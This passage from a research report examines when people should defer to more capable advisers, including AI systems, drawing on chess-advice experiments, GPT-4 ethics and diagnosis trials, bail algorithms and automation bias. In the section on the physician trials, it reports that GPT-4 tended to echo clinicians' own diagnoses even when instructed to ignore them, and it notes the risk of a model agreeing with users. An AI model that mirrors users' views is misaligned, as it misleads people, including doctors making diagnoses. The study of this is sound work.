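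Nguyen worries that people on an island choose their experts with the same abilities that they want the experts to correct. Someone with fairly sound values will pick advisers who improve them, while a racist will pick other racists. The result is a *runaway echo chamber*, which can form without laziness or bad faith. There are signs of such selection with AI. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people's trust in an AI moral adviser depends partly on whether they are comfortable with its kind of moral reasoning, and they trust it less when it makes utilitarian decisions, which aim at the greatest total benefit.

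### A newspaper ethicist and GPT-4

If morality is a cognitive island, it is hard to say what it would mean for an AI system to give better moral advice than a person. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". They took twenty dilemmas from the column, all published after the model's release, and gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that it would write in a similar style.

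The readers were 100 people from an online research platform, 69 business students and a panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. None knew which adviser had written what. Some rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, and the two advisers' ratings did not differ significantly. Others saw both pieces and chose the more useful one.

| Readers | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Online participants | 59.6% |
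| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |

Only the first figure differs significantly from an even split. Too few academics and clergy made the choice to show whether experts really have a weaker preference than lay readers.

The 59.6% result means that lay readers more often found the model's advice useful. It doesn't establish that the advice was morally better, because at least two other explanations fit equally well. The model may have written more persuasively, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their readers judged the substance and the delivery together. Or its advice may have been closer to what most readers already believed, and such advice tends to win a vote against more distinctive advice, whichever is right. Appiah suggested both explanations, according to Knowledge at Wharton, which quotes his phrase "cultural average" for what the model had found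 in its training data.

In medicine, researchers could choose between such explanations by seeing which patients recovered. With ethical advice, they can only ask more readers. The verdict of the academics and clergy would settle the matter only for someone who already had reason to trust their moral judgement, and Appiah's answers cannot be assumed correct either. The experiment supports the claim that readers found the model's advice about as useful as a respected columnist's. This is narrower than Terwiesch's conclusion that everyone now has access to ethical advice of the highest quality.

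A second experiment with 642 people tested the effect of knowing the source. When participants saw only the dilemma, they preferred to hear from an AI in 27.4% of cases. When they read both pieces of advice, they chose the AI's in 46.8% of cases if the sources were named and 53.7% if they were hidden. The first question was about whose advice people wanted and the later ones were about which advice was more useful, so the change in wording may explain part of the rise from 27.4%. The seven-point gap between named and hidden sources is better evidence of the source's effect, because the advice was identical. People may also follow advisers they trust less. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in twelve countries, found that participants trusted human moral advisers more but tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

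### Whether the criteria already require expertise

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that novices face much the same trouble well beyond morality, because using Goldman's criteria properly takes the expertise they lack. One criterion is agreement among experts. Some people who reject mainstream climate science attribute its consensus to groupthink, and to answer them, a novice has to judge whether the scientists are independent enough. But scientists must rely on one another's data and theories, and the right amount of reliance differs from field to field, so only someone who knows the field can recognise it.

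The other criteria have similar gaps. Credentials would not have exposed Frederick Seitz, who helped to cast doubt on mainstream science, because he had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Where a track record is easy to read, people have usually settled the dispute already, so the disputes that last tend to be the ones where the criteria don't help.

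Levy compares the novice to an *epistemic trespasser*, an expert who judges questions outside his own field. If a distinguished physicist is unreliable about viruses, a novice who decides between two virologists is unlikely to do better. Levy says people do use Goldman's criteria, but only to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its professors. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can apply the criteria just as carefully and end up more misled. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

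Levy seems right about disputes in which one side has learned to imitate the signs of expertise, and a capable AI system could imitate many of them. His argument has less force against Goldman's modest aim of giving one expert somewhat more credence than another. A drug company's study can deserve less weight than an independent one even if no outsider can say how much less. Levy's point about old disputes also applies less to AI, because a new model has no track record and testers can quickly produce a record that nobody has used yet.

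Levy would rather improve the signs of trustworthiness than train novices to read them. When buyers could no longer know sellers personally, trade associations, stock exchanges and government rules partly replaced personal reputation. Independent testing could play a similar role for AI advisers, provided that people already trust the testers.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose the judge has found an adviser who is clearly better than she is. Linda Zagzebski holds that the judge should let the adviser's view replace her own reasons, a position called *preemption*. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) explains that Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The rival *total evidence* view treats the adviser's opinion as one reason, perhaps a very strong one, to weigh with the judge's own.

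The main argument for preemption is that it makes the judge more accurate. Suppose that an adviser is right on 90% of two-choice questions and the judge on 60%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 questions, they would disagree on about 42, and the adviser would be right on 36 of those and the judge on six. If the judge always follows the adviser, she is right 90% of the time. If she gives her own reasons a little weight and keeps her answer in a quarter of the disagreements, with no skill in choosing which, she is right 82.5% of the time and loses a quarter of the 30-point gain from always following the adviser.

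Lange discusses three standard objections to preemption and thinks that AI makes each of them worse:

- The adviser may not know something that the judge knows. After a long run of successes, people may assume that an AI system has already considered everything they could add.
- Someone who has learned to trust a corrupt authority loses the means of finding this out. AI systems can also shape what people read, and Lange thinks they lack the hesitation and visible reasoning that might give a human expert away.
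- The judge gives up her own reasons and may get none in return. A doctor who adopts an AI diagnosis without knowing what it was based on is left with a conclusion and no grasp of why it holds.

The last two objections apply more to an image classifier than to a current language model, which can express doubt and explain its answers. But a model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer, so the doctor's difficulty doesn't disappear.

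Lange proposes instead that a person should defer by default to an AI system with a proven advantage. Under this proposal, the person should withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or when the person has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

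Two of these exceptions are hard to apply. When two comparable authorities disagree, the judge faces Goldman's original problem again. And to decide that an AI system has overlooked something, she has to guess what it considered. People with false theories, such as those who think that savings grow in a straight line, may keep finding reasons they believe the system missed. For many of these cases, Lange sensibly suggests giving the system the missing reason and asking it to reassess. That helps if the system weighs the reason on its merits instead of agreeing with the user.

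In practice, the two views are closer than they first appear. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, which assumes preemption, argues that identifying experts is a different task from telling when their judgement is authoritative. Someone who accepts preemption can therefore refuse to defer to a cardiologist about investments, much as Lange would. The two views still differ on what to do with private evidence when the adviser does have authority on the question.

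### The deference condition

Probability makes that disagreement more precise. Let A be the probability that the adviser gives to a claim H, and let P stand for the judge's own probabilities. The judge defers to the adviser about H if, for every value x that the adviser might give,

P(H | A = x) = x

Suppose a person learns only that a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.7. If she thinks the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that claims given a probability of 0.7 turn out true 70% of the time, her own estimate should also be 0.7. If she thinks only half of those claims turn out true, her estimate should be 0.5.

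A well-calibrated adviser can still be poorly informed. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about any particular day. A judge who looks out of the window and sees dark clouds should depart from the forecast.

With private evidence E, the right estimate follows from Bayes' rule, written here in odds:

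odds of H = x / (1 − x) × P(E | H, A = x) / P(E | not H, A = x)

People should depart from an adviser's estimate when their own evidence still bears on the claim once they know that estimate. Suppose an AI system gives a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, that a spot on a lung scan is cancer. The doctor then finds a ten-year-old scan from another hospital showing the same spot, unchanged. If that is sixteen times as likely for a harmless spot as for cancer, the odds fall to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, a probability of 0.2. But if the system had already taken the old scan into account, the doctor should normally multiply the odds by 1 instead of 1/16, which leaves the probability at 0.8.

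Preemption means staying at x whatever E is. According to this formula, that is a mistake whenever the last fraction differs from 1. A judge who could calculate the fraction correctly would do at least as well on average by using it as by staying at x. The best defence of preemption is that real judges often get the fraction wrong and double-count evidence that the adviser has already used.

The wider the capability gap, the stronger the judge's private evidence has to be to justify overruling the adviser. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 60%, the odds in a disagreement are 6 to 1 in the adviser's favour. To side with herself, the judge needs new evidence that is more than six times as likely if she is right as if the adviser is. If the adviser's accuracy rises to 99%, the evidence has to be more than 66 times as likely. A general feeling that something is off will therefore rarely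 be enough against a very capable adviser, but a specific fact the adviser never had, such as the old scan, still can be.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that AI systems are the right kind of thing to defer to. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that these systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They hold that a person who has properly learned to use an AI system can form a hybrid with it, and that the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. According to the summary in the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, they grant AI alone only weak authority in certain contexts.

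Another reason for doubt is accountability. Koskinen (2023) explains in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers largely accept that scientists need to trust one another when they depend on work they cannot check, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions. An AI system does not seem to be such an agent.

In 2026, Boisseau attacked the analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be a new case of something that is both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that AI systems can in many situations act much like human experts, advisers and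 peers, which raises many of the same questions about when to believe them. Lange goes further, arguing that AI systems already seem to serve as authorities and that this is a reason to reject theories that require an authority to have beliefs.

Much of this dispute matters only indirectly to a judge deciding whether to adopt an answer. The deference condition depends on how the adviser's probabilities relate to the truth, so a simple instrument could meet it. But understanding and accountability affect how likely a good record is to continue. An adviser who understands a subject is more likely to be right about an unfamiliar case, and a doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to take care even when nobody is checking.

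## Why people turn down correct advice from a better source

In the Lebanese experiment, chess players who knew their adviser was rated 2,335 still kept their own answer in about half of their disagreements with him, although a player needs strong evidence to conclude that someone with that rating is wrong. Bouacida and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong player's advice would narrow the gap between weaker and stronger players, since weaker players had more to gain from it. The advice raised both groups' accuracy by the same amount.

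### What the chess players gave up

The 102 players evaluated two sets of ten positions during tournaments in the summer of 2023. After one set they saw the answers of the strong adviser, who got 75% right, and after the other they saw those of the casual player, who got 15% right. 54 players knew which adviser had filled in which sheet, while the other 48 knew only that either adviser was equally likely to have filled in each one. To give players a reason to be accurate both before and after the advice, Bouacida and colleagues picked one of each player's forty answers at random and paid $10 in vouchers if it was correct.

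| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the strong adviser's answers | 32.9% | 41.2% |
| Correct afterwards | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Further gain from following the better source | 30.0 points | 22.0 points |

The last row compares the players' results with a simple rule: follow an adviser whenever the adviser's success rate is higher than your own. Both groups gained 9.6 points from the strong adviser but missed more than twice that by not following the rule. Bouacida and colleagues had not planned this comparison, because they hadn't expected players to ignore so much advice. Across all players, the groups differ by eight points in how much they missed, which is unlikely to be chance. Among players who knew the adviser's rating, the difference shrinks to 6.6 points (27.7 against 21.1) and could well be chance.

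Weaker players' behaviour towards an adviser they knew to be strong doesn't suggest that they are more stubborn.

| When players knew the adviser was strong | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with him at first | 66.5% | 58.2% |
| *Of those disagreements:* kept their answer | 46.8% | 52.5% |
| adopted his answer | 39.2% | 42.5% |
| moved only part of the way | 12.3% | 2.5% |
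| moved further away | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Weaker players kept their own answer slightly less often when they disagreed with the adviser, but they disagreed more often, so both groups rejected his advice on almost the same share of all positions, about 31%. Weaker players lost more accuracy with each rejection, however. Copying the adviser changes a player's answer only where the two disagree, so the whole difference in accuracy comes from those positions. For weaker players, the difference is 42 points spread over 66.5% of all positions, so a typical rejection loses about 0.63 of a correct answer. For stronger players, it is 34 points over 58.2%, or about 0.58. These figures are rough because the accuracies include players who did not know who was advising them.

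Weaker players also lost points by compromising. Suppose a player has marked 2.4 and the adviser says -0.7. If she settles on 0.7, she will be wrong whichever of them was right. Compromising makes sense when estimating a distance, where a smaller error is better, but it made little sense here because only an exact match earned money.

Players who didn't know which adviser they had showed no sign of being able to tell from the answers. In this group, weaker players kept their own answer in 64.3% of disagreements and stronger players in 79.7%. After adjusting for the position and the player's rating, Bouacida and colleagues found that these players were only about two percentage points less likely to keep an answer when the sheet came from the strong adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing who he was made players about nine points less likely to keep their answer,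 so they did respond to his reputation, though not enough.

### Hearing only one side's reasons

The best-documented reason for rejecting good advice is egocentric discounting, or giving one's own opinion too much weight. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of fifteen historical events, including the opening of the Suez Canal in 1869, and then showed them other students' answers. A student who first says 1905 and then sees an answer of 1830 could average the two and get 1867 or 1868, which is almost exactly right. Yaniv's students moved only 27% of the way to the advice on average, which in this case would give 1885. The advisers were about as accurate as the students they advised, so a weight near one half would have been reasonable, but 28 of the 30 students gave the advice less than that.

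Yaniv thinks this happens because people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A student may remember that her great-grandfather sailed through the canal as a young man, but she sees only the adviser's answer, 1830. If people weigh opinions by the evidence they can call to mind, they will favour their own even if they aren't vain. This explanation predicts that people who know more will discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their own opinions. Yaniv found that the more accurate half of his students did give advice less weight, 0.20 compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. The explanation also fits research, described in *Context of advice*, showing that people combine estimates well when their own is not among them, and even allow for differences in ability between advisers.

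Yaniv considers two rival explanations, that people flatter themselves and that they feel committed to what they have already said. He finds both less convincing because his students answered privately on a computer, earned money for accuracy and never had to justify themselves. The chess players were in a similar position, and the adviser's sheet gave them a column of marks without reasons.

Not seeing an adviser's reasons may be only part of why people discount advice. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 Berkeley students advice from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, on multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects. Students who saw a written justification did not give the advice significantly more weight than those who saw only the answer. Perhaps people give less weight to reasons supplied by someone else than to their own, even after reading them.

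### Advice that is far from one's own view

People also tend to discount advice more when it is far from what they already think. Yaniv took this idea from research on persuasion. In one older experiment, people who thought adults need seven or eight hours of sleep read a message recommending anything from eight hours down to none. The further the recommendation was from their view, the smaller the fraction of that distance they moved towards it.

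Yaniv tested whether the same holds for advice by having a computer choose advice for 48 students from 120 earlier answers to each question. On average, near advice was 24 years from the student's own answer, intermediate advice was 50 and far advice was 94.

| Weight given to advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

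In the earlier experiment, only the more knowledgeable students discounted distant advice. In another, with 76 students, the computer generated advice by adding or subtracting between 15 and 75 years from each student's answer. Both groups gave advice less weight when it was further from their own answer. The weight fell from 0.31 to 0.23 among the more knowledgeable students and from 0.38 to 0.30 among the less knowledgeable. The effect therefore seems reliable among people who know something about the subject but uncertain among others.

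It was also quite sensible for the knowledgeable students, whose own answers were wrong by about 35 years on average. When another student disagreed with them by 94 years, the other student had probably made the larger mistake. The same habit can mislead someone whose adviser is much better than she is. If the adviser is almost always close to the truth, a large disagreement mostly reflects her own error, so she should move further towards the advice.

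### The wish for control

Some people may reject advice because they want to make the decision themselves. Economists call what people give up for this a control premium, and Bouacida and colleagues suggest it as one possible explanation of their results. After the chess task, they tried to measure players' desire for control with a questionnaire adapted from one that psychologists published in 1979. Players' scores had no detectable connection with how often they kept their own answers.

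The experiment therefore gives no direct support to the idea that people reject advice because they want control. It doesn't rule the idea out either, because a general questionnaire may be a poor guide to how someone behaves when playing chess. Bouacida and colleagues still think it plausible that weaker players want control more or are more overconfident. They also mention that the connection could run the other way, since players who take advice well during training may become stronger as a result.

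### Aversion to algorithms

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to judge algorithms more harshly than people for making mistakes. Researchers have also found the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice from the start. Zhang told some students that their adviser was an AI chatbot and others that it was an expert, although all the advice came from the same model. The label made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave the advice, but they gave it less than half the weight it deserved.

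The chess adviser was human, and players rejected his advice about half the time, so people can turn down a lot of good advice without any dislike of machines. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues described earlier, labelling advice as human or AI did affect how people used it, but the direction of the effect varied by task. Attitudes to algorithms seem to add to under-reliance in some settings and reduce it in others.

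A quiz tournament shows how hard it can be to tell whether people reject an AI's advice out of aversion or good sense. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised matches in which teams of experienced players had AI teammates that could answer on their own. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI teammate interrupted to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence that AI for the rest of the game.

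Eight of the nine teams scored more points per game by silencing AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, even though silencing an AI after one mistake looks like algorithm aversion. Their timing was poor, however. They silenced an AI later than would have been best in 73% of cases, usually by a little, and too early in 18%, by almost ten questions out of twenty on average.

### Which causes grow with the capability gap

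Egocentric discounting adds more error as the adviser improves, even if people discount no more than before. When the adviser and the recipient are equally accurate, it adds little. Yaniv calculated that raising every weight on advice by 0.17, which would have brought his students close to the ideal on average, would have cut their final errors by only 3 to 6%. The table below uses the earlier formula for the best weight, under the same assumptions.

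| Adviser | Best weight | Weight given | Increase in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as the judge | 0.50 | 0.27 | 10% |
| Errors half as large as the judge's | 0.80 | 0.27 | 66% |
| Errors half as large as the judge's | 0.80 | 0.48 | 28% |

The 0.48 is the average weight people gave to high-quality advisers in the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues. People give more weight to better advisers, and Yaniv's less knowledgeable students gave advice more weight than the others did. In these examples, though, the best weight rises faster than the weight people give.

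The distance effect could grow too, because a judge who is further behind her adviser will disagree with him more often and by a wider margin. The weaker chess players disagreed with the strong adviser on two thirds of the positions. Yaniv's results suggest that true novices may not have this problem, since they sometimes gave distant advice as much weight as near advice. The people most likely to reject correct advice are probably those who know a subject well but have an adviser who knows it much better. They have plenty of reasons for their own view, and in their long experience, people who strongly disagreed with them were usually wrong.

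There is no evidence that people's wish for control depends on how much more capable the adviser is than they are. Algorithm aversion should shrink as systems improve, because people lose trust in a system when they see it make mistakes, and better systems make fewer. But people also lose trust when they only think they see a mistake, so a far more capable adviser could keep losing their trust by giving correct advice that looks wrong to them.

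### Physicians and GPT-4

In 2023, 50 American physicians spent an hour diagnosing up to six difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Half of them could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a median score of 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92%.

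Goh and colleagues did not record what the physicians thought before consulting the model, so we can't tell from the trial how many correct suggestions they saw and turned down, if any. Some physicians may never have seen the model's best answer. The 92% came from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions. A doctor who asks only about a drug's side effects won't learn that the diagnosis is wrong. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting could explain the result.

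A 2026 trial supports this suggestion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the same six cases to 70 clinicians and again used GPT-4, but changed how people worked with it. Each clinician pasted the whole case into a customised version of the model, which produced its own diagnoses and next steps, then a table showing where its analysis and the clinician's agreed or disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis before forming their own, and others only afterwards.

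| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with their usual resources | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Neither group of clinicians with AI differed significantly from the AI alone, although a trial of this size could miss a gap of a few points. The model was no better than in 2023, so it can't explain the improvement. The new procedure made sure that clinicians saw a full answer to the full case and every disagreement. This suggests that much of the loss in the first trial came from advice that never reached the physicians, or reached them in a form that was easy to overlook.

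However, this comparison is between two separate trials. Everett and colleagues had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and their clinicians had more experience with AI than those in the earlier trial. Among the clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. Flawed advice can also mislead physicians, which is the opposite problem from turning down correct advice.

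Everett and colleagues found that a judge can also lose good advice by influencing the adviser. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked how often all three of a clinician's diagnoses also appeared in the model's list. This happened in 3% of cases when the model answered first and in 48% when the clinician had already typed in an answer, even though the model had been instructed to ignore it. A doctor who gives such a system a mistaken diagnosis may get it back with a supporting argument instead of receiving correct advice.

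### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Research on bail looks directly at decisions to overrule an adviser, whereas the physician trials measured final scores. In a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, judges decide whether defendants can go home before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores these risks from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention, but the judge can overrule it.

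A lenient judge may overrule many recommendations to detain simply because she accepts more risk, even if she is no worse at predicting it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the researchers estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, but cases reach judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

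On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

The successful and less successful judges overruled the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The main difference seems to be that the successful judges used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain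 other, low-risk defendants.

This is close to what we would expect from the previous section's analysis of private evidence. Most of these bail judges acted as if they knew something relevant that the algorithm didn't, but only about one in ten had information good enough to justify overriding it or knew how to use what they had.

Beliefs about accuracy are probably not the only thing that affects whether people follow advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge whose released defendant commits a crime may expect less blame if the algorithm had recommended release.

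Elections seem to have a similar influence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more without noticeably improving their decisions.

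### Quiz teams that missed little

People don't always reject good advice, as the quiz tournament shows. On questions that a team had to answer together, the human players first agreed on an answer. They then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The humans' first answer was right 42.8% of the time and a randomly chosen AI teammate's answer was right 59.4% of the time, but the final answer was right 81.7% of the time.

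Gor and colleagues report that teams did not follow correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they could have been misled. Both errors were rare, but missed help was more common. The chess players, by comparison, kept their own answer in about half of their disagreements with an adviser they knew to be strong.

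Quiz answers are often easy to recognise, which probably explains part of the difference. Someone who can't think of a painter's name may know it is right as soon as she sees it, especially if the explanation connects it to a clue. The teams were also less committed to their own answers. In about half the cases they had no answer or no confidence in it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. This fits Yaniv's explanation, since people with few reasons for their own opinion have little to weigh against the advice.

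Teams were much more resistant to correct advice when one of the two AIs shared their wrong answer. In those cases, they failed to switch to the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that the strongest teams were especially prone to it. That label may be too harsh, because it is often reasonable to become more confident when an apparently independent adviser agrees with you, and here the wrong answer had two supporters to the correct answer's one. Perhaps the teams were wrong to treat the agreement as independent, since the same clue may mislead both people and AI systems.

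### Correct advice that the judge cannot use

Counting every rejection of correct advice as a mistake, as this report has done so far, is fair when the advice is complete in itself, like a chess evaluation, a diagnosis or a quiz answer. But advice is often only the first step of a plan, and the judge may have to carry out the rest alone. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how chess players who copy an engine's recommended moves often find that they don't know how to continue.

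Suppose a chess engine recommends a sacrifice to a player who would have chosen a quieter move. The invented figures below show her chances of winning after each move.

| | If the engine plays the remaining moves | If the player does |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's sacrifice | 80% | 40% |
| The player's quiet move | 65% | 55% |

A chess engine may recommend a sacrifice that would be the best move if the engine played the rest of the game, but that leaves a weaker player worse off than the move she would have chosen herself. She is right to decline it, because she can't follow it up well enough. Such advice is *correct but unusable* for her, though a stronger player could use it.

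Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to measure how often an engine's evaluation is of practical use. An engine that says White is ahead by half a pawn assumes that both sides will go on to play the best moves. Barthelemy asks how likely a human is to find them. At each turn, let Δ be the difference in value between the best move and the second best, measured in hundredths of a pawn, and let Δ₀ describe the player's ability to notice such differences. The chance of choosing the best of the two is then

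p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

The chance of finding a whole sequence is the product of these probabilities. Barthelemy takes the negative base-2 logarithm of this product to get the *entropy* of the sequence in bits. He uses sequences of eight moves, four by each side, and treats more than 4 bits as too much for most people to handle. The table gives the results for a case in which the best move is always better by half a pawn (Δ = 50).

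| Player | Δ₀ | Finds one best move | Finds all eight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 62% | 2% | 5.5 bits |
| Intermediate | 50 | 73% | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Expert | 10 | 99% | 95% | 0.1 bits |

Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. For a beginner, the average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game, close to the maximum of 8. For experts it was often below 4 bits, but they had trouble when neither side was ahead by more than a pawn, as in about 64% of the positions. He concludes that engine evaluations often have little practical value for most players and should also indicate how hard the moves are to find.

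The measure probably exaggerates the problem. When two moves are almost equally good, a player is likely to miss the better one, which raises the entropy, but missing it barely weakens her position. A position with many good continuations could therefore have a very high entropy and still be easy to play. Barthelemy also assumed the three skill levels and did not test actual beginners. Finding out whether advice is usable requires measuring how well a weaker player does after following it.

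Hamade and colleagues measured something much closer to this. They set up chess games between two teams, each with one strong and one weak engine. Before every move, a coin toss decided which of a team's engines would play it, without consulting the other. The weak engine, Maia, imitates human players rated about 1,100 on a popular chess website, roughly the site's bottom fifth. The strong engine was usually Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero. The strong engine has to find good moves that its partner can also follow up.

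The researchers then built strong engines that took the weak partner into account. One of them looked two moves ahead, considered every way the coin might fall and chose the move with the best average result. Its team scored 66.5% against the team led by Leela, counting a draw as half a win, but the engine scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. Another engine, which added a search of future moves to Maia, scored about 60% in a related game where the strong partner names the type of piece to move and the weak partner chooses the move. It scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess.

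The engine that looked ahead played slightly worse than Leela, giving up 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move compared with Leela's 1.16. But its weak partner gave up 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's weak partner, so the team gained more from the weak partner's better moves than it lost from the strong partner's worse ones. Some of the difference may come from the engine setting problems for the opposing weak player, which is also part of playing well in this game.

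Hamade and colleagues call this ability *skill-compatibility*. Strong human players seem to have it too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he names the piece and a weaker partner chooses the move, he often picks a worse option that suits the partner better. The experiments used simulated partners, and the engine that looked ahead had an exact model of its partner. An adviser to real people would have to estimate what each of them can do. Still, the results are good evidence that the best adviser for a weaker judge can be one that is less capable on its own.

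Unusable advice is likely to become more common as the capability gap widens, because a more capable adviser can recommend plans that depend on more steps the person judging them couldn't find. Whether advice is usable also depends on what further help is available. A chess player who gets a single hint needs to understand a sacrifice that the engine recommends, but not if he can consult the engine again before every move. A surgeon may be right to refuse a better operation that she has never performed, unless a colleague who performs it every week is available. Training can also make advice usable, as it has for grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play.

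Someone who rejects advice they can't use may still be doing so for the wrong reason. Suppose a chess player turns down an engine's sacrifice because she thinks it is a blunder, when in fact it is sound but she couldn't have followed it up. She is right not to play it, but she now wrongly believes the engine gave bad advice, and that may lead her to reject a later recommendation she could have used.

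## Following more advice and telling good advice from bad

A judge who rejects too much correct advice could decide to accept more, but she would then accept more of the adviser's mistakes along with more of its correct answers, unless she became better at telling them apart. How much advice people follow is separate from how well they tell good advice from bad, and many studies of over-reliance measure a mixture of the two.

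### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation and neglect evidence against it. It can lead to *omission errors*, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and *commission errors*, where they act on a wrong recommendation. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they wouldn't.

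*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. *Automation*, which compared people on the same events, found that the aid caused omission errors but modestly improved performance on events where it did not fail.

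### Wrong advice from language models

The GPT-4 trials described earlier gave physicians the model's own answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which researchers planted errors in some of the advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

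| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These scores cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the share of correct top diagnoses on them was about 29 points lower in the group that received the wrong advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell how much of this gap came from wrong advice harming one group and how much from correct advice helping the other.

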